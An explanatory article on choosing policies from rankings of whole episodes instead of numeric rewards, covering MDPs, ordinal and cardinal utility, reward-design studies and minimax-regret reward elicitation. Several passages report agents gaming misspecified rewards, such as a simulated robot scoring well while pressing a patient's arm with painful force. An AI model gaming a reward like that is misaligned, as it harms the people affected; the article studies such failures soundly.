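# Ranking whole episodes instead of specifying a numeric reward

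## Decisions over time, rewards and rankings

Many problems in artificial intelligence involve an agent that acts over a series of steps without knowing what each action will lead to. Examples include a robot crossing a city and a program running the machines in a data centre. Researchers usually state the agent's goal as a numeric reward. The agent receives a number at every step and tries to make the total as large as possible on average. People find it hard to choose these numbers.

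Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016) argue in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* that eliciting a reward function from an expert is burdensome, because the expert has to balance several criteria against each other and may have to set many parameters. They therefore assume only a strict weak ordering on episodes, which is a ranking, with ties allowed, of complete runs of the task. They choose between courses of action by a quantile of that ranking, such as the median, instead of an average.

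### The Markov decision process

The usual model of acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. For every state $s$ and action $a$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance that the next state will be $s'$. The process starts in an initial state $s_0$ and runs for $T$ steps, where $T$ is called the horizon. A reward function assigns a number $r(s,a)$ to each step. The theory also covers tasks that never end, but rankings of complete runs are easiest to understand when runs do end.

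A decision process is "Markov" if the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto, in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, recommend reading this as a requirement on the description of the state, which must include anything from the past that affects the future. For example, the state of a robot that may run out of power must include its battery level.

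One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, return to its base to recharge. Searching on a low battery sometimes drains it completely, and then a person has to rescue the robot. Each can earns a reward of 1 and each rescue a reward of −3. These two numbers define the robot's whole goal. One rescue cancels the reward from three cans because Sutton and Barto chose −3 rather than, say, −2 or −30.

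A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the simplest case it looks only at the current state and gives each available action a probability, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which may be 1 for a single action. A policy may also take account of how many steps remain, or of what has happened so far. An episode is one complete run of the process, with all its states and actions:

$$h = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}, s_T).$$

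Many papers use the word "trajectory" for the same thing. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones possibly scaled down:

$$G(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 1$ the return is a plain sum, and at smaller values distant rewards count for less. If the office robot finds a can, finds another and then needs a rescue, the plain sum is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, which is worse than an episode in which it earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the return is 1 + 0.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, which is better than earning nothing. So the reward function and the discount factor together determine how episodes compare.

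### A policy as a lottery over episodes

If the world were fully predictable, choosing a policy without any randomness of its own would amount to choosing an episode. The agent could look through the episodes within its reach and take the one with the highest return. Under chance the agent can choose only the policy, and the policy then gives every episode a probability. For a policy that looks only at the current state, this probability is a product, with one factor for each choice of the agent and one for each response of the environment:

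$$P_\pi(h) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Decision theorists call a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery. A policy is a lottery over episodes, so choosing a policy means choosing among lotteries.

The reward function appears nowhere in that product. One can strike the rewards out of an MDP and still work out exactly which episodes a policy would produce and how often. What one loses is the means of comparing two policies. The standard comparison uses the expected return, the average of the returns weighted by the probabilities:

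$$J(\pi) = \sum_h P_\pi(h)\, G(h).$$

Sutton and Barto use the term "reward hypothesis" for the view that all goals and purposes can be well understood as maximizing an expected sum of rewards.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three episodes, in which a car completes its trip safely (return 10), stays parked (return 0) or crashes (return −50). It adds a lottery with a 90% chance of the safe trip and a 10% chance of the crash. The lottery's expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so ranked by expected return, it is worse than a certain safe trip and better than staying parked.

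A person's preferences could thus enter in two places. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, start from preferences over lotteries, which means the person has already compared the risky drive with the parked car. Gilbert and colleagues start from preferences over episodes, which requires far less of the person. Three episodes make only three pairs to compare, but there are infinitely many lotteries over them.

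### What counts as a ranking

Write $h \succ h'$ when episode $h$ ranks above episode $h'$, and say that two episodes tie, $h \sim h'$, when neither ranks above the other. The relation $\succ$ is a strict weak ordering if it meets these conditions for all episodes:

- **Asymmetry.** If $h \succ h'$, then $h' \succ h$ does not hold.
- **Transitivity.** If $h \succ h'$ and $h' \succ h''$, then $h \succ h''$.
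- **Transitivity of ties.** If $h \sim h'$ and $h' \sim h''$, then $h \sim h''$.

The conditions rank the episodes from worst to best, with ties allowed. Gilbert and colleagues call the groups of equally ranked episodes wealth levels, even where no money or other quantity is involved. Three episodes can be ranked in 13 ways: six without ties, six with one tied pair, and one in which all three tie.

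Transitivity rules out circular preferences. The usual argument for it is that circular preferences cost money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for a preferred one. Starting with A, the collector pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the original stamp and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that the collector will keep paying whatever has happened before, which a real collector might refuse to do. Circular preferences also pose a simpler problem for anyone who wants to use them to guide an agent, because no option in the circle is best.

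Transitivity of ties is easier to violate. The same encyclopedia entry describes a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one more grain than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may well rank each neighbouring pair as a tie. Transitivity would then require the first and last cups to tie, but someone who prefers coffee without sugar would certainly rank the first higher.

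The condition also does not allow the expert to leave episodes uncompared. Suppose an expert ranks episode $h$ above $h'$ but has no idea how either compares with a very different episode $k$. If "no idea" is recorded as a tie, then $k$ ties with both $h$ and $h'$, so the condition requires $h$ and $h'$ to tie with each other, which contradicts the expert's ranking. Although a strict weak ordering needs no numbers, it therefore still requires an expert who can place every episode in a single ranking.

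### Ordinal and cardinal scales

One can always number a ranking of finitely many episodes by assigning 1 to the worst, 2 to the next worst, and so on, with tied episodes sharing a number. A number assigned to a whole episode that agrees with the ranking in this way is called a utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that a preference relation on a finite set has such a utility function exactly when it is complete (for any two options, either one is preferred or they are tied) and transitive.

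These numbers, however, convey only the order of the episodes. The utilities 1, 2, 3 represent the same ranking of three episodes as 1, 2, 300 or −50, 0, 10. Any strictly increasing renumbering, meaning any change that keeps larger numbers larger and equal numbers equal, preserves the ranking. Such a scale is called ordinal, and as *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) notes, it contains no information about the intensity of a person's feelings.

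A cardinal scale also fixes how large one difference is relative to another. In degrees Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 30 is twice the step from 10 to 20, and this remains true after conversion to Fahrenheit. A cardinal scale can be renumbered only by a transformation of the form $u' = c\,u + d$, where $c$ is positive and sets the new unit, and $d$ sets the new zero point.

This distinction matters for an agent that acts under chance because the agent compares averages. If every utility $u$ becomes $c\,u + d$ with $c > 0$, every expected utility changes in the same way, and the best lottery remains the best. Other increasing renumberings can change which lottery is best. In the car example, if the value of a crash changes from −50 to −100, the safe trip still ranks above staying parked, and staying parked still ranks above the crash. But the expected value of the risky drive falls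 from 4 to −1, so the car should now stay parked.

The same gap arises in the training of language models, where the data often consist of people's choices between two responses. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm relying only on such ordinal comparisons can always find the most preferred model. In their example, one model gives slightly better responses to two prompts out of three, while its rival avoids a dangerous medical error on the third. Counting wins favours the first model. They average over prompts instead of chance events, but the comparisons again omit how much one improvement matters compared with another. The theorem concerns what an algorithm can guarantee for every possible preference and every set of available models, so comparisons may still be enough in particular cases.

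### The parcel

A delivery robot has to bring a parcel across town. The parcel can arrive early, arrive late or get lost, and its owner ranks these outcomes in that order. The robot makes only one decision, which is whether to take the main road or a shortcut from the depot. This is an MDP with a horizon of one step, two actions and three possible episodes, one for each outcome.

| Route | Early | Late | Lost |
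|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

The numbers in the table are probabilities. A parcel sent by the main road is certain to arrive late. One sent by the shortcut has a 70% chance of arriving early and a 30% chance of being lost.

Give an early parcel utility 1 and a lost one utility 0. This costs nothing, since a cardinal scale leaves the unit and the zero point free. A late parcel then has some utility $b$ between 0 and 1. The expected utility of the main road is $b$, and that of the shortcut is

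$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7.$$

So the shortcut has the higher expected utility exactly when $b$ is below 0.7. At 0.7 the two routes are equally good, and above it the robot should take the main road.

The ranking requires only that $b$ lie strictly between 0 and 1, and reasonable owners can fall on either side of the threshold. If the parcel is a cake for a party this afternoon, late is nearly as bad as lost, so $b$ might be 0.1 and the robot should try the shortcut. If it is a passport for a journey next month, late is nearly as good as early, so $b$ might be 0.95 and a 30% risk of losing it would be foolish. Both owners rank early above late and late above lost. Asking them to compare more pairs of outcomes would not tell them apart, because three outcomes make only three pairs and both owners have already given the same answer for each.

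To distinguish them, one could offer the owner a choice between a parcel that is certainly late and a gamble between early and lost, and vary the odds until the owner is indifferent. If the owner judges gambles by expected utility, the chance of "early" at that point is $b$. Frank Ramsey suggested this way of measuring utility in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later built their theory of expected utility on it. The method requires the owner to compare lotteries, and a ranking of episodes doesn't include such comparisons.

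## Why numeric rewards are hard to specify

The parcel's owner had to supply only one number, the utility of a late parcel. Larger tasks need many such numbers, and nobody can find them by watching the environment. An engineer can estimate transition probabilities by recording how often each action leads to each state, but rewards depend on what a particular user wants. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, note that reinforcement learning research often treats rewards as observable, which they call a "convenient fiction". They argue that specifying rewards is difficult because people struggle to turn good and bad into exact numbers, must do so for every state and action, and can confuse a state's reward with the value of what it leads to.

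### Turning good and bad into numbers

In the earlier car example, a safe trip had a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A penalty five times as large as the benefit of a trip may sound severe. But if the chance of a crash is $q$, the expected return of driving is

$$10(1-q) - 50q = 10 - 60q,$$

which is above zero whenever $q$ is below 1/6. The car should therefore set off even if it will crash on one trip in seven. To keep it parked unless the risk is below one in 100,000, the designer would have to set the return of a crash at about −1,000,000. Few people would arrive at that number by asking themselves how bad a crash is.

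Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, made this kind of calculation for published research on self-driving cars. They worked out the relevant returns for nine of the ten papers they examined closely. In seven of the nine, a car that drove well and then crashed halfway earned more than a car that stayed parked. For each reward function, they also calculated how many kilometres per collision would make driving exactly as good as not driving. They roughly estimated how often legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 crash, and found that even under the strictest reward function, a car could crash 2,000 times as often and still earn more than a parked one. One of the nine papers concerned a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply.

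The designers may have cared more about crashes than these results suggest. A car that is still learning crashes often, and a heavy penalty can teach it to stay parked, so designers have a reason to choose a mild one. Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty could start low and rise to its true level as the driving improves. Even so, we can't infer from the published numbers how bad the designers thought a crash was.

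### A number for every state and action

Regan and Boutilier give the example of a computing system that divides its resources between servers as demand changes. They built a tiny version with two servers, three levels of demand for each, and three units of resource. There are nine combinations of demand and ten ways to divide the units, counting those that leave some unused, which makes 90 states. Each action chooses one of the ten divisions, so there are 900 state-action pairs, and each needs a reward.

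The problem's structure reduces the work, because each server's gain depends only on its own share and level of demand. The reward is the sum of the two gains minus the cost of moving units. A server can hold zero to three units at three levels of demand, so 12 numbers describe its gains and 24 describe the gains of both. But no convenient formula gives these numbers, and finding even one requires a server to run intensive optimization and simulation. Well-chosen questions can leave many of the 900 pairs unexamined, but someone still has to answer questions about the rest.

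### Confusing reward with value

The value of a state is the total reward expected from that state onwards. A visit to the dentist has a low reward but a high value, and someone who calls it "good" probably means its value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant observes. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it would do better to look for a healthier ice cream.

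They also constructed an example with three states in which this confusion leads to the worst possible behaviour. The states could be ordinary life, a queue for concert tickets, and the concert. A day of ordinary life has a reward of 0, a day in the queue −1, and a day at the concert, say, 100. Tickets rarely go on sale, so an agent that looks for a queue has a 1% chance of finding one each day. Once in the queue, it can stay there or go on to the concert, after which it returns to ordinary life. An agent that always goes on to the concert spends an average of 100 days in ordinary life for each day in the queue and each day at the concert, so it earns (100 − 1)/102, or about 0.97 a day.

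Now suppose the designer gives the queue a reward of 5, because queueing leads to concerts. Moving on then earns (100 + 5)/102, or about 1.03 a day, while staying in the queue earns 5 a day, so the agent will queue for ever. Its true reward is −1 a day, and no policy does worse. Marklund and colleagues proved that, in their example, any fixed degree of confusion between reward and value, however slight, has this effect if the final reward is large enough and the opportunities are rare enough.

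### Balancing several criteria

The concert-goer cared about only one thing, so did not have to balance several criteria, the problem Gilbert and colleagues describe. Knox and colleagues list many criteria for a car: progress towards the destination, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside.

Even progress alone can be hard to measure. By a natural measure, the share of the route covered, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway does as well on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before they start. Knox and colleagues would certainly prefer the second taxi.

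The designer then has to combine the measurements. A driver who breaks the law may face a fine, a day in court or time in prison, and there is no obvious way to put these on a single scale. Designers commonly multiply each measurement by a weight and add the results. When Knox and colleagues asked how the driving researchers had chosen their rewards, all eight teams that described the process had used trial and error. They trained an agent, looked at what it did, adjusted the weights or the criteria, and tried again until they were satisfied.

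### Ordering the step rewards is not enough

Ranking the step rewards from best to worst takes the expert less work than assigning numbers to them. Sometimes a ranking is all the expert can give, for example when the rewards stand for levels of risk such as "low" and "high". However, *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) uses a two-state process to show that such a ranking leaves much undetermined.

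In state 1 the agent can choose action $a$, which earns a small reward and keeps it in state 1, or action $b$, which earns a big reward but has a 50% chance of moving it to state 2. In state 2 the only action is $a$, which earns nothing and returns the agent to state 1. Episodes never end, and a discount factor of 0.5 keeps their returns finite.

Suppose the big, small and zero rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Always choosing $a$ from state 1 is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which comes to 2. Let $V$ be the value of always choosing $b$ there. The agent earns 2 at once. After that it is equally likely to be in state 1, which is worth $V$, or in state 2, which is worth $0.5V$ because the agent needs one unrewarded step to get back. Therefore

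$$V = 2 + 0.5\,(0.5V + 0.5 \times 0.5V) = 2 + 0.375V,$$

which gives $V = 3.2$, so $b$ is the better choice. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, the order is the same, but always choosing $a$ is now worth 18 and always choosing $b$ only 16. In general $b$ is better exactly when the big reward is more than 1.25 times the small one, and the order of the rewards does not determine whether it is.

The order of two episodes can also change. An example is a run in which the agent chooses $b$ once, lands in state 2 and then chooses $a$ forever, compared with a run in which it chooses $a$ from the start.

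| | Rewards 2, 1, 0 | Rewards 10, 9, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: always $b$ in state 1 | 3.2 | 16 |
| Policy: always $a$ | 2 | 18 |
| Episode: $b$ once, state 2, then always $a$ | 2.5 | 14.5 |
| Episode: always $a$ | 2 | 18 |

The discounted counts of rewards in each run explain the change. The run that starts with $b$ has 1 big reward and 0.5 small ones, while the other has no big rewards and 2 small ones. The run with $b$ therefore has more big rewards (1 versus 0) but fewer rewards that are at least small (1.5 versus 2). An order over step rewards settles a comparison only if one run's count is at least as high as the other's in every such category. Weng calls this test "generally not very discriminating".

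An expert who ranks whole episodes gives information that can't be deduced from the order of the step rewards. For example, if the expert ranks the run that starts with $b$ above the run of $a$ alone, the rewards cannot be 10, 9 and 0. With the lowest reward fixed at zero, the larger of the other two must be more than 1.5 times the smaller.

The sizes of the rewards do not matter when only one value differs from zero. If reaching any goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0, changing the 1 to 100 only rescales the rewards, so the best policies stay the same. Weng proved that this holds for any two non-zero values with the same sign. But learning algorithms often struggle with such rewards, because an agent that has not yet reached the goal gets no feedback on whether it is getting closer. Designers then add rewards for intermediate steps, which makes the sizes matter again.

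### Experiments with people who write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning write rewards for a small game. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, its thirst returns at random, and it should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. The participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise expresses the aim exactly, and every algorithm they could choose could learn from it.

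In 53% of cases, the submitted numbers failed to encode the task because, for at least some placements of the food and water, the policy that was best by those numbers was not the best at avoiding hunger. The participants spoke aloud as they worked, and 83% of them judged how good each state was in isolation. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. An agent gets the highest total from these numbers by drinking forever, because it collects 0.3 at almost every step without risking thirst on the way to the food.

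Trial and error also tied the rewards to particular algorithms. Twenty-two participants tried several reward functions and ended with one that worked at least in the easier placements. Of these, 15 had tried another that did much better with one or more standard algorithms but did not choose it. The results show that trained people often get rewards wrong, but Booth and colleagues counted errors in only one game. They did not measure how demanding the participants found the work, and nobody in the experiment stated the aim in any other way.

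Muslimani and colleagues measured effort in a 2025 experiment with the same game. They tested the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a score that compares a reward function with a person's ranking. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs on which the two agree minus the number on which they disagree, all divided by the total number of pairs, so it ranges from −1 to 1. In the car example, a person might prefer staying parked to a drive with a 10% risk of a crash, even though the drive has the higher expected return. The safe trip, the parked car, the risky drive and the crash make six pairs, and the person and the reward function disagree only on this one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

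Eleven practitioners repeatedly chose between two ready-made reward functions to find the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 episodes. When they saw only the ranking and the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 93% with the score and 95% with the score and a diagram. They rated their workload on a 1-to-7 scale at 3.19 without the score, 1.96 with it, and 1.83 with both the score and the diagram. So it takes effort to see what a reward function implies, and a ranking can reduce that effort once it exists. However, the "expert" ranking came from the game's own measure of success, and the researchers did not count the time a person would need to produce one.

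Choosing between two reward functions is easier than writing one. In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared pairs of video clips. Six participants saw an alignment score after every change, and agents trained on their final weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the five participants who worked without the score. Those with the score also reported a workload about 30% lower. The groups were small and results varied widely within each, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Even with the score, participants changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it.

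The most direct evidence that numeric rewards take more mental effort to specify comes from people with little or no training in AI. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed 15 people videos of simple robot and driving tasks and asked them to specify the behaviour in two ways: as a goal, by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and as a table of rewards. Participants took 149 seconds on average to specify the rewards and 82 seconds to specify the goals. They rated the workload at 12.7 for rewards and 9.4 for goals, on a scale from 0 to 20.

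Yet they got the rewards right more often (47% of cases, against 18% for goals). Many had listed as goals facts that were true only partway through, such as that the robot was holding a suitcase it later put down. When Rani and colleagues made such changes clearer in the videos, five new participants did about equally well with both methods. Rewards therefore took more effort but didn't lead to more mistakes, at least in small tasks where nothing happened by chance. This experiment compared rewards with lists of goals, and none of these studies compared the effort of writing rewards with the effort of ranking episodes.

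Since the driving survey and the first experiment with the hunger game, researchers have used language models to do much of this trial and error. The model writes a reward function as computer code, a program trains an agent on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of such methods, reports that these rewards typically far outperform ones written by people. The comparison uses benchmark scores, and a high score did not always mean good behaviour. In simulated walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the two researchers who rated them judged all nine to move unnaturally. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.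 Automation can spare people from adjusting the numbers, but they still have to say what they want in a form that a program can check.

### Where numbers come naturally

Some tasks already have a numeric measure of success. Regan and Boutilier make an exception for settings with simple, objective, observable criteria, and a program that trades shares can use its profit as its reward. Knox and colleagues suggest extending this to driving by expressing every effect of a trip in money, so that the effects could be added without weights. They were surprised by how much existing figures cover. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so reducing one person's risk of death by one in a million is worth $11.60.

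Such a figure removes the need to invent a number, but people can still dispute whether it is the right one. Time is also easy to count, but equal amounts of it need not matter equally. For someone with a train to catch, the minute the train leaves matters more than the ten minutes before it. Money raises a similar problem when outcomes are uncertain. A company that sends thousands of parcels may be content to maximize its average profit, since gains and losses largely even out. Someone with only one passport may refuse to risk it on a gamble that is favourable on average, even when every outcome has a price.

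## Asking an expert for reward values

When no price is available, an expert can supply reward values by answering questions, which researchers call reward elicitation. Enough questions could measure every reward precisely, but an agent needs only enough information to choose a good policy, which can take far fewer questions.

### The standard gamble

The simplest such question is whether the owner would prefer a parcel that is certain to arrive late or one that arrives early with probability $p$ and is otherwise lost. Decision analysts call this a standard gamble, and it would tell the parcel's two owners apart. If early has utility 1 and lost has utility 0, the gamble's expected utility is $p$. An owner who maximizes expected utility will then choose the late parcel if its utility $b$ is above $p$, and the gamble if $b$ is below $p$. Each answer puts a bound on $b$ without the owner having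 to name a number.

To measure $b$, one can start with the interval from 0 to 1 and repeatedly ask about its midpoint. Each answer halves the interval, so after seven answers it is 1/128 wide and $b$ is known to within 0.01. The passport's owner, whose $b$ is 0.95, would choose the late parcel at 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375, the gamble at about 0.969 and 0.953, and the late parcel again at 0.945. That leaves $b$ between 0.945 and 0.953.

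The robot doesn't need this precision. Its choice depends only on whether $b$ is above or below 0.7, so a single question at $p = 0.7$ is enough to make it. Even with repeated halving, the robot could have stopped after two answers from the passport's owner and one from the cake's owner.

In a larger problem, it's harder to see which questions matter because a reward's importance depends on how often a good policy collects it, and which policies are good depends on all the other rewards.

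### Choosing a policy before the rewards are certain

Wang and Boutilier studied this problem for single decisions in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*. Regan and Boutilier extended the approach to MDPs. They replace the reward function with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of feasible reward functions, which are all those that fit what the expert has said so far. At the start, the expert or the designer gives a lower and an upper bound for each reward. The program then asks bound queries of the form "is $r(s,a)$ at least $x$?" A yes raises the lower bound to $x$, and a no lowers the upper bound to $x$. An expert who finds this too abstract can instead compare the reward with a gamble between the best and the worst reward, which is called a standard gamble.

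At any point the program may have to choose a policy although many reward functions are still feasible. Let $f(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. The policy's expected return is then

$$r \cdot f = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, f(s,a).$$

These counts determine the policy, so $f$ can stand for the policy itself. Its regret under a reward function $r$ is the return it loses compared with the best policy for $r$:

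$$R(f, r) = \max_{g}\, (r \cdot g) - r \cdot f.$$

Its maximum regret is the loss under whichever feasible reward function makes that loss largest, and the minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any policy can achieve:

$$MR(f, \mathcal{R}) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} R(f, r), \qquad MMR(\mathcal{R}) = \min_{f} MR(f, \mathcal{R}).$$

Regan and Boutilier choose the policy that achieves this minimum. If the minimax regret is 0.1, the chosen policy is at most 0.1 worse than the best one, whatever the expert's true rewards are. If the minimax regret is zero, the policy is optimal, and the expert needs to answer no more questions, even if most rewards remain uncertain.

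In the parcel example, the only unknown is $b$. The main road loses $0.7 - b$ if $b$ is below 0.7, and the shortcut loses $b - 0.7$ if $b$ is above 0.7.

| Feasible values of $b$ | Maximum regret, main road | Maximum regret, shortcut | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the minimax regret is lower than the maximum regret of either route because the robot may choose between them at random. Before any questions, it minimizes its maximum regret by taking the main road with probability 0.3. Its regret is then 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 if $b$ is 0, and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if $b$ is 1.

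An older approach, maximin, chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return over the feasible rewards. Suppose the owner's answers have narrowed $b$ to between 0.69 and 1. The main road is then worth at least 0.69 and the shortcut exactly 0.7, so maximin chooses the shortcut. But the shortcut could be as much as 0.3 worse than the main road and is at most 0.01 better, so minimax regret puts almost all the probability on the main road.

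### Finding the worst case

Minimax regret is hard to compute because a policy has to do well against every pair of a feasible reward function and a rival policy. Regan and Boutilier use constraint generation, which starts with a short list of these pairs. The method finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret against the listed pairs, then searches all the others for the pair that gives this policy the largest regret. It adds that pair to the list and solves the problem again, stopping when no other pair gives the policy more regret than the listed ones do.

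For the parcel, the list might begin with the case in which $b$ is 0 and the rival policy is the shortcut. The best response is to take the shortcut, which gives zero regret in that case. The search then finds that if $b$ is 1, the main road beats the shortcut by 0.3. With both cases on the list, the best response is the random choice, with a regret of 0.21. No other case gives a higher regret, so the program finishes after two rounds.

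### Choosing the next question

Regan and Boutilier compared two rules for choosing bound queries. One rule, "halve the largest gap", finds the reward with the widest interval and asks about its midpoint. This can waste questions on situations that no sensible policy would enter. Their other rule, "current solution", multiplies the width of each interval by how often the current minimax-regret policy collects that reward:

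$$\text{score}(s,a) = f(s,a)\,\bigl(r^{+}(s,a) - r^{-}(s,a)\bigr),$$

where $r^{+}(s,a)$ and $r^{-}(s,a)$ are the highest and lowest values that the reward can still have.

The program asks about the midpoint of the interval with the highest score. An interval 10 wide scores 0.1 if the policy collects that reward 0.01 times on average. An interval 2 wide scores 10 if the policy collects the reward five times, so the program asks about it first.

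In tests of the method, simulated experts answered queries using a hidden reward function. On random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, the method found near-optimal policies in fewer than 50 queries and reached zero regret in fewer than 100. These problems have 50 state-action pairs, so finding a near-optimal policy took less than one query per pair. Locating every reward to within a hundredth of its initial range by repeated halving would have taken 350 queries. The server problem, with 90 states and 10 actions, needed about 200.

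Maximin was much less effective for choosing which questions to ask the expert. It measures how badly a policy might do but not how much the agent could gain from knowing more, and a question is worth asking only if the answer could lead to a better policy.

### Fewer unknown rewards

The number of questions also depends on how many numbers the reward function contains. Often the reward is a sum of parts that each depend on one feature of the situation. In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2011) developed questions for such rewards and tested them on server management and assistive technology.

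Their assistive example is a system that guides a person with dementia through washing their hands. It can wait, give increasingly intrusive prompts or call a caregiver. The reward is the sum of a large bonus for finishing, a small bonus for quick progress, and penalties for delay and for each intervention. It has only 12 unknown numbers, even though there are thousands of combinations of state and action.

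Even so, finding the minimax-regret policy can take too long for a conversation with an expert. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) sped up the calculation by considering only nondominated policies, those that are optimal for at least one feasible reward function. A policy's maximum regret can always be found by comparing it with one of these. Test problems with 64 states had on average about two nondominated policies when the reward had two unknown numbers, 760 when it had six and 6,116 when it had eight. But a small selection was often enough. In problems with 256 states and six unknown numbers, using 500 policies brought the error in the minimax regret below 2%, and each calculation took less than half a second.

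A fixed selection of policies was too crude for the hand-washing system, which had 12 unknown numbers. Regan and Boutilier reported in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* that the guaranteed limit on regret stopped falling after about 40 questions, at 18% of its initial level. They then let the program use the ten seconds before each answer to discard policies that earlier answers had ruled out and add new ones. With this change, the program cut the limit to 20% after about 12 questions and found the optimal policy after about 60.

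Sixty questions is about five for each of the 12 unknown numbers, enough to halve every interval five times, to 1/32 of its original width. So finding the exact optimum took about as many questions as measuring all 12 numbers fairly precisely. The method saves many more questions when a good policy is enough. Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy later did the heavy computation before asking any questions. They approximated the set of nondominated policies without the user, then asked questions to narrow down the rewards.

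### Comparing bundles of rewards

A bound query is still about a single number. In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, Weng and Zanuttini (2013) assume the order of the step rewards is already known and instead ask a human tutor to help compare sequences of rewards. For example, the tutor might say whether one low and one high reward together are at least as good as two medium ones.

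Their method adapts value iteration, a standard way of solving an MDP. Value iteration finds the best action in each state when one step remains, uses the results to find the best action when two steps remain, and continues until the values hardly change. Without numeric rewards, the program can't calculate these values, so it records how many rewards of each kind an action leads to on average, with later ones discounted, and compares these lists.

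Sometimes the order of the rewards already decides the comparison, because one list has at least as many rewards at or above every level. Otherwise the program checks whether all the reward functions that fit the tutor's earlier answers agree. If $v$ and $v'$ are the two lists, it computes

$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\, (v - v') \cdot r.$$

If this is zero or more, $v$ is at least as good as $v'$ under every feasible reward function. The program repeats the test with the lists swapped, and asks the tutor only if both tests fail. The feasible reward functions form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and each answer removes part of it.

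The earlier two-state process shows how few questions this can take. Action $a$ always earns a small reward. Action $b$ earns a big one, but half the time the agent also has to take an unrewarded step. Each step of delay halves a reward's weight. The big reward is set to 1 and the lowest to 0, and the small reward is $y$.

With one step left, $b$ is better. With two steps left, $a$ gives a small reward followed by a big one at half weight, for a total of $y + 0.5$. Action $b$ gives a big reward followed by a 50% chance of another at half weight, for a total of 1.25. Action $a$ is better only if $y$ is above 0.75, so the program asks the tutor to choose between 1.25 big rewards and half a big reward plus a small one.

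If the tutor's true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, then $y$ is 0.5 and the tutor chooses the 1.25 big rewards. From this one answer, the program can settle every later comparison in favour of $b$. If the true rewards are 10, 9 and 0, then $y$ is 0.9 and the tutor chooses the other bundle. The program needs one more answer to learn that $y$ is above 0.8, and then it settles on $a$. In both cases it finds the best policy without learning the exact value of $y$.

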